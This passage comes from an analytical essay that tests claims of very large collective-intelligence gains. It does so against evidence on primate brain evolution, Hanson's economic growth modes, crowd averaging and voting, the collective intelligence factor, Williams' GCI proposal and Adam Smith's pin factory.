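The essay's primate example is also the easiest to test. Evans and colleagues write that primate intelligence "scaled with social group size, not habitat difficulty", citing a 1998 paper by the anthropologist Robin Dunbar. Dunbar's social brain hypothesis is that primates evolved large brains to cope with the demands of group life, such as remembering who is allied with whom.

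Even if the hypothesis is true, it fits the essay poorly. It explains why individual primates have larger brains, a kind of hardware upgrade that Evans and colleagues say did not drive the earlier jumps. It also does not imply that the group itself can think.

The original evidence was that species living in larger groups have a higher neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex (the outer layer of the brain, which handles much of perception and reasoning) divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. The proportion of fruit in their diet showed no such relationship. *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien et al., 2017) used a much larger sample and accounted for body size and how closely the species were related. It found that diet predicted brain size, but several measures of sociality did not. Fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters, perhaps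 because fruit is harder to find or supplies more of the energy that a large brain needs.

The contradiction comes largely from the choice of data and of what to measure. In *Whatever you want*, Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019) tested six common explanations of brain size on 40 primate species. They ran every possible combination of the six, which gave 63 statistical models, with each explanation appearing in 32. For total brain size, fruit was statistically significant in 26 of its 32 models, and the number of females in a group was significant in 4. For neocortex size, fruit was significant in none, and the number of females was significant in all 32.

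Wartel and colleagues also reanalysed the 2017 results. The effect of fruit was no longer significant when they used more complete data on diet and other traits, and the effect of group size became significant when they used different brain measurements. They also reanalysed "Dunbar's number", the estimate that the human brain can cope with a group of about 150. Their estimate was 22, with a 95 percent prediction interval from 0.000001 to about 310 million people. They concluded that the evidence did not justify treating any of these explanations as the main one.

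Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, replied in defence of the social explanation with a review of 44 earlier analyses. Social measures were associated with the neocortex ratio in all 6 studies that tested this, but with relative brain size (brain size after allowing for body size) in only 7 of 15. A leafy diet was associated with small relative brain size in 6 of 7. They argue that absolute brain size and the neocortex matter most for cognition, while relative brain size mostly reflects whether an animal can meet the brain's high energy needs. They also criticise the diet data that DeCasien and colleagues used.

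This reconciles many of the results and matches the pattern that Wartel and colleagues found with the neocortex. But it is a comparison of p-values from studies that often use the same brain measurements, as Shultz and Dunbar acknowledge, so the 44 analyses amount to far fewer than 44 independent tests.

Other recent work mostly finds some support for both explanations. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, modelled how the brains of 128 species changed as their diets and mating systems changed. Diet, mating system and group size together explained 31 percent of the variation that remained after accounting for body size. More complex mating systems generally went with larger brains, and leaf eating with smaller ones. In their model, doubling group size would shrink the brain slightly, by 2.7 percent over the 73 million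 years of the family tree. *Why big brains*, a comparison of primates and carnivores, found that diet appeared in all the best models for primates, and also found some support for sociality. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, now concludes that primate brains grew as species came to rely on large groups for protection from predators, but could grow significantly only in species that ate more fruit.

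So the essay's "not habitat difficulty" is wrong, or at least far too confident. Group living probably did contribute to larger brains in primates, but it needed a diet that could support them. The social explanation is weaker outside the primates. The titles of *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) and *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains in eusocial African mole-rats* (2018) state their findings. Eusocial mole-rats live in colonies where most members help to raise the offspring of a few breeders. They are among the most cooperative mammals, but they don't have especially large brains. Yet they support the general thesis of Evans and colleagues better than the monkeys do, because any gains the colony makes from cooperating come without better individual brains.

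### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson quantified the jumps between growth modes. He used De Long's estimates of world output, but replaced the oldest population figures with newer estimates based mostly on genetic evidence. This gave him 54 data points over two million years. He expressed output as the number of people it could support at a subsistence income, so for most of the period his figures nearly equal the population.

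A curve of steady exponential growth can't fit this record, because growth got faster. Hanson instead combined several exponential curves, each with its own starting size and doubling time, and had a computer choose the values that minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of output. He tried adding the curves together, and then a more flexible formula:

*C* = (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*)

Here *x* is the old economy, *y* is the new one and *a* controls how suddenly the new one takes over. When *a* is 1, the two add up. When *a* is very large, the total equals whichever is larger, so the switch is instantaneous. A small positive *a* gives a slow transition. Hanson's best fit for *a* was 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. He suggests that farming displaced foraging quickly because the two competed for land and labour, while industry and farming helped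 each other.

| Mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode | Growth in total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | | |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 150 times | 480 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 250 times | 190 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140 times | over 590 times |

The last column compares total output at the end of each mode with what the earlier modes alone would have produced. Each gain is two to three orders of magnitude, though not per person. The farming and industrial accelerations happened while human brains stayed much the same. Hanson suggests, though by his own account only weakly, that the industrial mode may have come from a scientific way of developing and spreading knowledge through networks of specialists. The number of scientific journals has doubled about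 every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. If he is right, better-connected minds produced a gain of more than a hundredfold in total output.

Hanson then asked what a fourth economic mode would look like. If the next speed-up were as large as one of the previous three, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the May 2000 version of the paper, he found it hard to avoid concluding that a very dramatic change was likely within a century. By December, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode might appear.

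The weaker wording is more appropriate. The brain-size mode tracks the largest brain in the animal kingdom rather than output, and Hanson notes that it isn't directly comparable to the other modes. Without it, only two speed-ups remain, too few to estimate how much speed-ups vary. The foraging rate depends largely on three population estimates: 10,000 people two million years ago, half a million around 750,000 BCE, and about 4 million in 10,000 BCE. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found that its conclusions didn't seem sensitive to the estimates before 10,000 BCE, but the foraging mode is based almost entirely on those estimates.

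The forecast also depends heavily on the formula. When Hanson added the curves, he needed four of them, and the predicted next doubling time ranged from about 18 days to 4 years. He tested both this sum and the formula he preferred on data up to 1900. The sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred formula predicted 22-fold.

More recent growth is also slower than the preferred formula implies. The formula puts the midpoint of the change to industry in 2020, when the growth rate should be the average of the old and new rates, giving a doubling time of about 12.5 years. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019. De Long's adjustment for new goods, which Hanson's figures include, might shorten those 19 years to about 16, still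 well above the prediction.

Roodman points out that if the model's curves run through the whole two million years, the industrial economy already existed among our ape-like ancestors but was too small to notice. With a doubling time of 6.3 years, it would have been smaller than today's by a factor of about 10 to the power of 95,000, which is far less than one atom's worth of industry. Hanson's more sensible interpretation is that a new mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology. If he is right, we can't infer from past accelerations whether there is another threshold ahead.

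There may not have been separate modes at all. Roodman fits the record since 10,000 BCE with a single process in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger:

growth rate = *s* × *y*ᴮ

In this equation *y* is world output, *s* is a constant, and *B* is the strength of output's effect on the growth rate. Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. The full model adds random shocks. On a graph scaled so that the equation plots as a straight line, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as only small, gradual deviations from the line.

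This curve also has the absurd consequence that output becomes infinite in a finite time, with 2047 as the median date. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar equation to population and found that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed to about 1 percent a year. Roodman doesn't take the infinity literally, but thinks it suggests that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth make it seem. What matters for the analogy with evolution is that two very different models fit much the same record. Only one of them has jumps in the past, so we need to accept that model before we can ask how large the next jump will be.

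### Humans and chimpanzees

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees has produced a long argument, mostly among people who want to predict how quickly AI will improve. A human brain is three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's, with much the same general layout. The two lineages separated perhaps seven million years ago, a short time by evolutionary standards. Yet humans have built cities and spacecraft, while chimpanzees use simple tools such as sticks to fish for termites.

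Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, concludes that fairly small improvements in an individual brain can have enormous returns. He argues that if extra brainpower had soon stopped being useful, our ancestors would not have kept evolving larger brains, which use a lot of energy. He adds that chimpanzees have had as much time as we have to develop a culture but have accumulated very little.

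Hanson gives more of the credit to culture. Once our ancestors could copy one another reliably, each generation could start from what the last one knew, and even a slight advantage in copying could lead to a huge difference after thousands of generations. On this view, the gap between a modern human and a chimpanzee reflects all of that accumulated knowledge, and the difference between their brains may be much smaller.

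Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes a different objection. Chimpanzees are quite good at surviving and reproducing in a forest, which is what evolution selected them for, but it hardly selected them for building technology at all. When technology and culture became important to our ancestors' survival, evolution began to select for those abilities, and they improved rapidly because nothing had improved them before. A designer who had aimed at them from the start would have made much steadier progress. The sudden gap between chimpanzees and humans may therefore reflect what evolution was selecting for more than the nature of intelligence.

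Much of the disagreement is about whether the decisive change was in general reasoning or in the ability to learn from others. Comparing other primates doesn't separate the two very well. Shultz and Dunbar found that innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and forming coalitions tend to occur in the same species, and that a single statistical factor accounts for 52 percent of the variation in these behaviours. An ancestor that became better at learning from others may well have become better at solving problems too.

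The timing favours Hanson. By his own figures, foragers took 224,000 years to double their numbers, and people with modern brains spent most of their history as foragers. If better brains alone brought large returns, those returns took a very long time to arrive. But Yudkowsky is right that chimpanzees have never achieved the same result, however long they have had, so the brain was at least necessary. The most plausible view is that a change in the brain made accumulation possible and that most of the accumulation then happened through culture.

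None of these positions gives much support to the forward claim. If Yudkowsky is right, the precedent is an argument for better individual minds. If Hanson is right, it shows the value of going from almost no accumulated culture to a great deal of it, which humans can do only once, and further additions may help much less.

### Comparing species without prices

People often express the gap between humans and other animals as a difference in accumulated value. Williams, for example, says humans have accumulated orders of magnitude more than any other organism. But chimpanzees have no prices, so we have no figure for their wealth to divide ours by. If we count their wealth as zero, the ratio is infinite, and no later gain could be comparable.

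Physical units avoid this problem. The following figures are rough, and assume that there are about 250,000 chimpanzees.

| Unit | Humans | Chimpanzees | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 8 billion | 250,000 | 32,000 |
| Total body mass | 400 million tonnes | 10,000 tonnes | 40,000 |
| Total energy use | 20 trillion watts | 25 million watts | 800,000 |
| Energy use per individual | 2,500 watts | 100 watts | 25 |

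Population shows how successfully a species has spread, but it tends to be higher for species with small bodies. There are more than a million ants for every person. Total body mass, or biomass, corrects for body size, but the world's cattle have more of it than humans do. Neither measure includes anything that an animal builds or knows.

Energy use is the measure closest to economic output, because it includes the fuel people burn in engines and power stations as well as the food they eat. By this measure, the gap between the two species is almost six orders of magnitude in total but only 1.4 per individual. This is similar to the growth of human output since 10,000 BCE, where most of the gain also came from population growth. But wasted energy raises the measure too. A badly insulated house uses more energy than a well-insulated one, and a more efficient society might have more knowledge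 but use less energy.

All of these ratios also depend on the chimpanzees. People have cleared their forests and hunted them, which makes the human lead look larger. If half the remaining chimpanzees died, the first three ratios would double even though humans had accumulated nothing more. Comparing humans with earlier humans is safer. A forager with a campfire may have used a few hundred watts, so energy use per person has grown about tenfold since then, a smaller gain than the comparison with chimpanzees suggests.

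Doubling time needs no prices either, and it applies to brains, populations and economies. It measures speed rather than size, so it can't show how much anyone has accumulated. It is also meaningful only for comparing things of the same kind, so the fact that some bacteria double every 20 minutes when they have enough food tells us little about economies. Within a single economy, however, doubling time is the unit that would show a new growth mode soonest. World output now doubles roughly every 20 years, and at that rate would take about 130 years to grow a hundredfold. If a new form of organisation cut the doubling time to two years, that growth would take about 13 years, and the change would be obvious after two or three.

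## Combining judgements and solving problems in groups

The simplest way to combine judgements is to average them. When several people guess how many sweets are in a jar, some guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. If each person's guess has a variance (average squared error) of σ² and their errors are unrelated, the average of *n* guesses has a variance of σ²/*n* (Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues, 2025, *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence*). The typical error is the square root of the variance, so the average of 100 people's guesses is ten times as accurate as one person's guess, and a hundredfold gain in accuracy takes 10,000 people.

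But people also make the same mistakes. If the jar has a thick false bottom that nobody notices, everyone will guess too high, and averaging can't correct this. When the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*, and *s*² is the variance for one person, the formula becomes:

variance of the average = *s*²[(1 − *r*)/*n* + *r*]

The first term shrinks as more people join, but the second doesn't. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of one person's.

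| Number of people | Unrelated errors (*r* = 0) | Partly shared errors (*r* = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 32 | 57 |
| 100 | 10 | 51 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 50 |

If the correlation between people's errors is 0.25, the typical error of their combined judgement never falls below half that of one person, however large the group. The world's whole population would do no better than four people whose errors were uncorrelated, and the first ten people provide most of the improvement. A hundredfold gain in accuracy requires a correlation of 0.0001 or less, which is hard to imagine among people who went to similar schools and read the same news.

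Discussion can reduce the shared part of the error, because one person may notice the false bottom and tell the others. Stafford, in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, describes an experiment that began with 5,180 people at a TEDx event. In a laboratory version, small groups discussed the questions and agreed on answers, and the average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd. Each group had five people, so 20 people did better than 5,180, about 260 times as many.

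Most of the 5,180 people were probably adding almost nothing. If the correlation was 0.25, any 20 people who never spoke to one another would have had a typical error only about 7 percent larger than the crowd's. Discussion saved many people's time, but it didn't improve the answer by more than two orders of magnitude.

### Majority votes

For yes-or-no questions, people can vote instead of averaging. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published what we now call the jury theorem. If voters err independently, and each is right with the same probability above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100 percent as the group grows. For example, if each person is right 60 percent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75 percent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 percent. If each person's probability of being right is below one half, larger groups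 are more likely to be wrong. At 40 percent, the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 2 percent of the time.

The size of the gain depends on whether one counts wrong answers or right ones. Going from one voter to 101 cuts wrong answers about 20-fold but multiplies right answers by only 1.6. Adding still more voters could make mistakes millions of times rarer, but the number of right answers could never be more than two thirds higher than with one voter.

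Mistakes matter much more when a single one ruins a long piece of work. Suppose a calculation has 100 steps, a person gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and nobody can tell until the end whether something went wrong. A person working alone will complete the calculation correctly about 0.6 percent of the time. If 11 people vote on every step and their mistakes are independent, they will almost always succeed. The group therefore produces about 170 times as many correct calculations as a person working alone, or about 15 times as many per person.

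Voting alone therefore produces a total gain of more than two orders of magnitude, but the gain shrinks sharply if people tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each step has a 2 percent chance of containing a trap that makes everybody err, and that these traps account for part of each person's 5 percent error rate. The 11 people will then succeed only about 13 percent of the time, which is 22 times as often as one person but only twice as often per person. Mistakes can usually be caught with less work, too. For example, an accountant can check that two totals agree, and a programmer can run the program.

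### Diversity

Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) made the bolder claim that a team of randomly chosen problem solvers can beat a team of the best individual ones. In their computer model, 2,000 random numbers are arranged in a circle, and a solver tries to find a high one. Each solver has three fixed jumps, such as 3, 7 and 11 places ahead. It moves whenever a jump leads to a higher number and stops when none does. In a team, each solver starts where the previous one stopped.

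Ten solvers chosen at random found numbers about two points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the ten solvers who did best alone. The best solvers tended to use similar jumps, so they got stuck in the same places. Shared errors cause a similar problem in averaging.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to the same effect, but the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) argued that it is close to trivial. The theorem assumes that whenever the search is stuck short of the best answer, some solver can improve on the current one. A large enough random team will include that solver, so the team always reaches the best answer. The opposing team consists of copies of the single best solver, and the copies add nothing. Thompson also thought the computer model showed only that randomness is useful in a search, and nothing about diversity among people.

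She seems right about the theorem. The model still illustrates the sensible point that ten people who think alike may be little better than one. But the advantage it shows is only about 2 percent, both in total and per person, since both teams had ten members. The scale also stops at 100, so the model could not have shown a gain of several orders of magnitude even if diversity could produce one.

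### The collective intelligence factor

Most real groups talk, argue and divide up tasks, which a formula for averages doesn't capture. Psychologists have therefore tried to measure how well whole groups perform. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups. They recruited 699 people and randomly assigned them to groups of two to five.

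In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as brainstorming, visual puzzles, moral judgements and planning a shopping trip. They then played checkers against a computer. In the second study, 152 groups ended with an architectural design task.

Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single factor accounted for 43 percent of the variance in scores in the first study and 44 percent in the second, and the next factor for less than half as much. Woolley and colleagues called the first factor the collective intelligence factor, or *c*. A factor analysis always finds a first factor, and by the test they used, chance alone could have given it about 28 percent. When they estimated only the variance the tasks shared, the figures for the two studies were 31 and 35 percent.

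The factor, *c*, predicted the checkers results fairly well, with a correlation of 0.52, while the average intelligence of the members did not predict them significantly. Across both studies, *c* had a correlation of only 0.15 with average intelligence and 0.26 with the members' ability to read emotions from photographs of eyes. It was lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking. If these results hold up, choosing who talks to whom, and how, could matter more than choosing clever people.

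Other researchers have disputed both the factor and its independence from individual intelligence. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reexamined six samples and found that the factor explained little of the variance on many of the tasks. They also pointed out that low effort could inflate it, because groups that stop trying do badly on every task, which makes the scores look related even if no general ability connects them. Woolley and two co-authors published a reply, *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018).

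Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies and reached almost the opposite conclusion from Woolley and colleagues. According to a passage quoted in *High-performing teams*, individual IQ "accounted for around 80% of group-IQ differences".

Woolley or her collaborators had collected 12 of the 19 samples that existed by late 2019, and they found the factor in all 12. Independent researchers collected the other seven, and none fully replicated the result. The pattern is worrying, although most of the samples on both sides were too small to detect modest correlations reliably.

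*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and reported strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence. The way a group worked together predicted this factor best, followed by the skill of its members. This is the largest body of evidence, but it is not an independent replication, because Woolley and another of the original researchers co-wrote the paper. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) analysed a dataset of the same size and now favours a model with separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning under the general one. Groups probably have some tendency to do well or badly across tasks, but it is unclear how much of it comes from anything other than their members' ability and effort.

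We can see how large a gain *c* could represent without settling this dispute. Woolley and colleagues published the raw scores from their first study. In the brainstorming task, the best of the 40 groups produced 55 ideas, the average group 28, and the worst 9. In a typing task, the best group scored 1,169 and the average 596. So the best group did about twice as well as the average on each of these tasks, and six to eight times as well as the worst. All the groups had three members, so the ratios per person are the same.

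Improving *c* itself would bring less. A group one standard deviation above the average has a higher *c* than about five sixths of all groups. In the same data, that advantage goes with about 15 percent more ideas and 35 percent more typing. Gains of this size would be useful to a company, but they fall far short of a factor of ten.

We also can't use the factor to say that one group is a thousand times as intelligent as another, because it has no true zero. Researchers set the average to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. In the first study, scores ran from −2.67 to 1.56, so the ratio of the highest to the lowest is negative. Adding 100 to every score wouldn't change the ranking, but it would make the ratio between any two groups close to 1. Temperature in Celsius has the same problem, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

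IQ scores work in much the same way. By convention the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, so a score of 200 corresponds to about one person in 76 billion, not to twice the average ability. To say that a group is a thousand times better, we have to count something with a true zero, such as correct proofs per month.

### When teams beat their best member

A manager choosing between a team and the best available individual wants to know which will do the job better, not how the team ranks among other teams. Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) tested this with 1,200 people in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*. Participants assigned students to dormitory rooms, given how much each student liked each room and rules about who could live next to whom. The researchers could make the task harder by adding students, rooms and rules without changing anything else. They tested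 everyone alone, then randomly assigned them to work in interacting groups or independently.

On simple versions of the task, the groups were less efficient than the most efficient individual. On complex versions, they were more efficient, and as fast as the fastest individual. Their solutions were slightly worse than the best individual's, but the time they saved more than made up for it. According to MIT Sloan's summary (2021), as problems get more complex, the overhead of working in a team, such as time spent talking, stays about the same, while the benefit of dividing up the problem grows.

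Efficiency here means the quality of a solution divided by the time it takes. If a group is no faster than the fastest individual, and its solution is no better than the best individual's, its advantage over the most efficient individual can't exceed the quality of the best individual's solution divided by the quality of the fastest individual's. For a tenfold gain, the fastest individual's solution would have to be at most a tenth as good as the best. Most people can find a tolerable set of rooms, so the group's advantage was probably less than twofold.

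The group's advantage was also in total performance, not performance per person. A team of three that takes as long as its fastest member would alone uses three times as much labour. This can be worthwhile in an emergency, when speed matters more than labour, but three people with three separate problems might do better working alone.

These laboratory tasks are small, which limits what we can conclude from them. *Better together*, a later experiment with a similar room-assignment task, used nine students, six rooms and eight constraints in its harder version. There are about 10 million possible assignments, which a laptop could check within seconds. Participants rated the mental effort at only about 5 out of 9. If the benefits of teamwork keep growing with complexity, teams might have a much larger advantage on more complex tasks, such as designing an aircraft.

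The type of task matters too. *The Task Space*, a framework for research on teams, cites a 1940 study that found groups were better at puzzles that needed originality and insight, but not at routine ones. If a group only divides up work that each member could have done, *n* people normally can't finish it more than *n* times as fast, so there is no gain per person. A larger gain requires members to do together what none of them could do alone, however long they tried. Andy Williams claims that his proposed platform, GCI, would make this possible on an enormous scale.

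### An IQ of 421 billion

Williams gives by far the largest estimate of what a group could achieve. He treats an IQ of 100 as the ability to navigate 100 units of volume in his "conceptual space" per unit of time. To find the volume for all of humanity, he assumes that people on average share a quarter of their ideas with a quarter of other people, and reduces the total by each of these fractions:

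100 × 7.5 billion × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 421 billion

This is 4.2 billion times the IQ of one average person, a gain of 9.6 orders of magnitude. But it is essentially a headcount, with 7.5 billion people counted as 4.2 billion to adjust for overlap. The group's IQ per person is 56, lower than the 100 each person started with. The formula would also give 1,000 strangers a combined IQ of 56,250, if they could think as one.

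The discount doesn't quite work. If nobody shares any ideas, the first fraction is zero and the combined volume should be the full 750 billion, but the formula still subtracts a quarter because of the second fraction.

A more serious problem is that members' knowledge overlaps more as the group grows. An educated English speaker might know 30,000 words. The *Oxford English Dictionary* covers about 600,000, only 20 times as many, even though English has about a billion speakers, because nearly every word that one speaker knows is also known to many others. Words are an extreme case, since a word that only one person knows is useless, and people's specialised knowledge and personal experience overlap much less. Even so, the ten-millionth accountant adds very little to what the others know about accounting.

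The estimate also depends on how fast the group thinks. Williams assumes that the group can get through its whole conceptual space as quickly as one person gets through theirs. He acknowledges that a different assumption could change the result by orders of magnitude, but says it is more useful to imagine a global brain that answers at the pace of a conversation. If the group took a week over something that takes an individual an hour, its IQ would fall to about 2.5 billion. Because Williams assumes the group's speed, which is one of the main things to find out when estimating its intelligence, his calculation shows little.

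Communication would also have to take almost no time or effort. If everyone on earth asked one question and everyone else spent one second on each, getting through them all would take each person about 238 years without sleep. Pilgrim and colleagues note that the effort needed to communicate can grow rapidly with group size, and that signals carrying more information are more prone to error. They agree with Williams that a group has vastly more possible states than an individual, but stress that it can't necessarily use them all.

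421 billion is the IQ that a group would need to navigate the whole conceptual space, not a measurement of what any group can do, so Williams needs a further argument that GCI would reach it. He compares a mind to a bird that the wind can carry 100 miles in any direction. If the bird could find its way around only one square mile, it could never reliably return to its nest. He argues that a stable mind must likewise be able to navigate its entire conceptual space, and so must a stable GCI.

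However, people get by without doing this. Someone can know the rules of chess perfectly and have a stable mind without ever discovering the best opening move, although in principle it follows from the rules. A GCI could similarly be stable and useful while exploring only a tiny part of what its members know. Williams says that researchers have yet to confirm the notion of a conceptual space experimentally, so the units he measures the gain in may not correspond to anything.

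### What the platform would need

The practical part of the proposal doesn't depend on the number. Williams, in *Deducing the Properties Required by General Collective Intelligence Platforms*, describes a system that could find any useful piece of reasoning in the group and apply it wherever it fits. Together, this design and the paper with the IQ estimate call for:

- a complete semantic model, which means a description of each idea so full that nobody has to guess what its author meant
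- a common set of basic operations, so that the platform can break down anyone's reasoning and reuse the parts
- a way to generalise a problem or solution from one field so that people in another can recognise and use it
- a measure of how well each method works in each context, and of how well each person would carry out each step
- enough stability for the platform to keep working, and enough flexibility to adapt when conditions change
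- networks that can grow to any size, and that create enough value to pay the people who take part
- any number of software agents working on behalf of each person, so that most questions never have to reach a human being

Williams proposes the agents as a solution to the problem of the 238 years. They might solve it, but only if each agent had a good model of what its owner knows and how that person reasons. Much of a person's skill is hard to put into words. A nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse without being able to explain why.

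The semantic model is probably the hardest part. Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge in a form that computers could reason with, and it was still incomplete when he died in 2023. Williams wants to cover everyone's specialised knowledge too. Language models can now translate between the vocabularies of different fields without a formal model of this kind, so a less ambitious version of the platform may not need one.

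Williams wrote that nobody had yet built the extensive library of semantic models, and that only a brief summary of his full design had been published. He had defined approximations for the missing functions and thought they could deliver some of the benefit. He also said that probably nobody else knew of the work, partly because he had no PhD or university post.

He has proposed two kinds of test, one of which would measure a working GCI. He estimates that an exam able to detect an IQ of 421 billion would need 421 billion questions, so he suggests having a program generate them and testing the group on a random sample of perhaps 7,500. If the group answered 90 percent of the sample correctly, its score on the full exam would almost certainly be within about one percentage point of that.

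Writing the exam is much harder. Williams accepts that asking people to add different pairs of single-digit numbers is really asking the same question repeatedly, and a program that generates billions of questions would probably repeat itself in the same way. For a smaller exam, he would build each question from a different pair of concepts. He calculates that about ten concepts would be enough for 200 questions, but ten concepts give only 45 pairs, and 200 questions would need 21 concepts.

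The other test, his staged experiment, is more practical because it could begin without a finished platform. Williams proposed to survey the effective altruism community, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good, and have them check whether a small part of GCI improved their decisions in a narrow area. He connected the experiment to a ten-phase programme intended to close a $23 trillion funding gap for the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, with $15 billion coming from the first three phases.

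There appear to be no published results from either test. A survey would also be weak evidence unless Williams compared the decisions with those of similar people who didn't use his method, because spending longer on a question may by itself improve a group's decision.

A controlled comparison would be fairly cheap. A researcher could give an early version of the platform to half of 40 three-person groups and count how many problems each of the 40 solves in a day. In Woolley and colleagues' data, the best of 40 ordinary groups did only about twice as well as the average, so even a tenfold gain would be obvious without statistical tests.

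## Dividing work among specialists

A group can also give its members different tasks, so that each person needs to learn only some of the skills the group uses. Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) by claiming that this division of labour accounts for most of the improvement in what people can produce. His example of a pin workshop is still the best-known evidence that organising people differently can multiply their output by a hundred or more.

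### Why specialists produce more

In *Of the Division of Labor*, his first chapter (online at Econlib), Smith gave three reasons why dividing labor raises output, the first of which was practice. A blacksmith who had never made nails could make 200 or 300 bad ones in a day, and one who made them occasionally could make 800 to 1,000. Smith had seen boys who did nothing else make more than 2,300 each. That was 8 to 12 times as many as the beginner made, but less than 3 times as many as the blacksmith who already knew the job. Each boy still made the whole nail, from blowing the bellows to shaping the head, so the gain came from having one trade rather than from splitting the trade into steps.

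Smith's second reason was that people lose time when they switch tasks. A weaver with a small farm has to walk from the loom to the field, and tends to dawdle before starting again. The possible gain is limited by how much time was being lost. Someone who loses a fifth of the day to switching can produce at most 25 percent more by staying on one task, and a tenfold gain is possible only for someone who was losing nine tenths of the day.

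Smith's third reason was special tools, since he thought that workers who spend all day on one operation are likely to invent a machine for it. He told the story of a boy who tied a string to the valve of a steam engine so that it would open by itself while he played. Edwin Cannan, who edited Smith's text, called the story largely mythical. Reason's *Adam Smith Needs a Paper Clip* reports that John Howe's pin-making machine raised output per worker about tenfold in the early nineteenth century, and Howe was a doctor rather than a pin worker. But specialisation also makes machines worth buying, whoever invents them. A household that needs a few hundred pins a year has no use for a machine that makes thousands a day.

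A fourth reason matters more for complicated products. The physicist César Hidalgo uses the word "personbyte" for the most that one person can know. If making something takes more knowledge than that, as an airliner does, people have to split the knowledge between them. We can't express this gain as a ratio, because one person working alone would never finish an airliner.

### The pin factory

Smith had seen a workshop where ten men made about twelve pounds of pins a day. With more than 4,000 pins to the pound, that is 48,000 pins, or 4,800 for each man. He thought that an untrained person working alone might not make one pin a day and certainly couldn't make twenty. Each man in the workshop therefore made between 240 and 4,800 times as many pins as such a person would. The ratio is the same for total output if we compare the ten men with ten people working separately.

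Smith's figure for the workshop is plausible. *Pin making in the eighteenth century* (Peaucelle, 2009) uses French archives to estimate that pin-makers in Normandy produced about 5,000 pins per person per day. But Smith compares the workshop with a person working alone who has no training and doesn't know how to use the equipment. His ratio therefore includes the value of learning the trade and having the right tools, and overstates the gain from dividing the work.

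It is fairer to compare the workshop with a trained pin-maker who does every operation. A French report of 1723 implies that such a person could make about 2,000 pins a day, according to Conversable Economist's *Adam Smith and Pin Making* (2022). *How Adam Smith Found Inspiration in French Texts on Pin Making* (Peaucelle and Guthrie, 2011) similarly mentions a source Smith did not consult, in which output without specialisation was a hundred times higher than he believed.

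| Compared with | Pins per person per day | Gain per worker |
|---|---|---|
| An untrained person, Smith's low figure | 1 | 4,800 times |
| An untrained person, Smith's high figure | 20 | 240 times |
| A trained person doing every operation | 2,000 | 2.4 times |

Even a factor of 2.4 may be too high. Peaucelle found that French workshops with 20 workers were no more productive per person than those with three or four, and concluded that specialising did not appear to raise output. The small workshops also divided the work a little, so this comparison doesn't quite test the effect of having no division of labour. But if dividing the work more finely had brought large gains, the big workshops should have been much more productive per person.

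One person could make so many pins because much of the saving comes from working on several at once. A worker sharpened 25 to 40 pins together, and could tin 200,000 in one batch. Peaucelle (2005), in *Raisonner sur les épingles*, attributes large productivity gains to working in batches, which doesn't require specialists. The economist Joan Robinson argued that one worker could do Smith's 18 operations on 18 different days and produce as much per person as 18 specialists (as recounted in Fresh Economic Thinking's *Adam Smith's Pin Factory*). She seems right about the time lost in switching, but less so about practice and tools. Her worker would be mediocre at some operations and leave most of the equipment unused on any given day.

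The count of 18 separate workers was mostly a misunderstanding. Peaucelle and Guthrie count eight or nine trades. They think Savary, who compiled the 1723 report, got his figure of 25 by counting the people in a set of engravings, although the artists had drawn some operations several times to show how the tools worked. A workshop also could not easily have kept 18 specialists busy. At the speeds a French engineer measured in 1739, one person could cut wire for 420,000 pins a day, while a person fixing on the heads could do at most 12,000. One cutter could therefore supply 35 headers, and in practice he went from workshop to workshop.

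Dividing work can also save money without increasing output. Charles Babbage pointed out in 1832 that an employer who splits up a job can pay skilled wages for only the skilled parts. That is a good reason to hire specialists, but part of the saving is lower pay for some workers.

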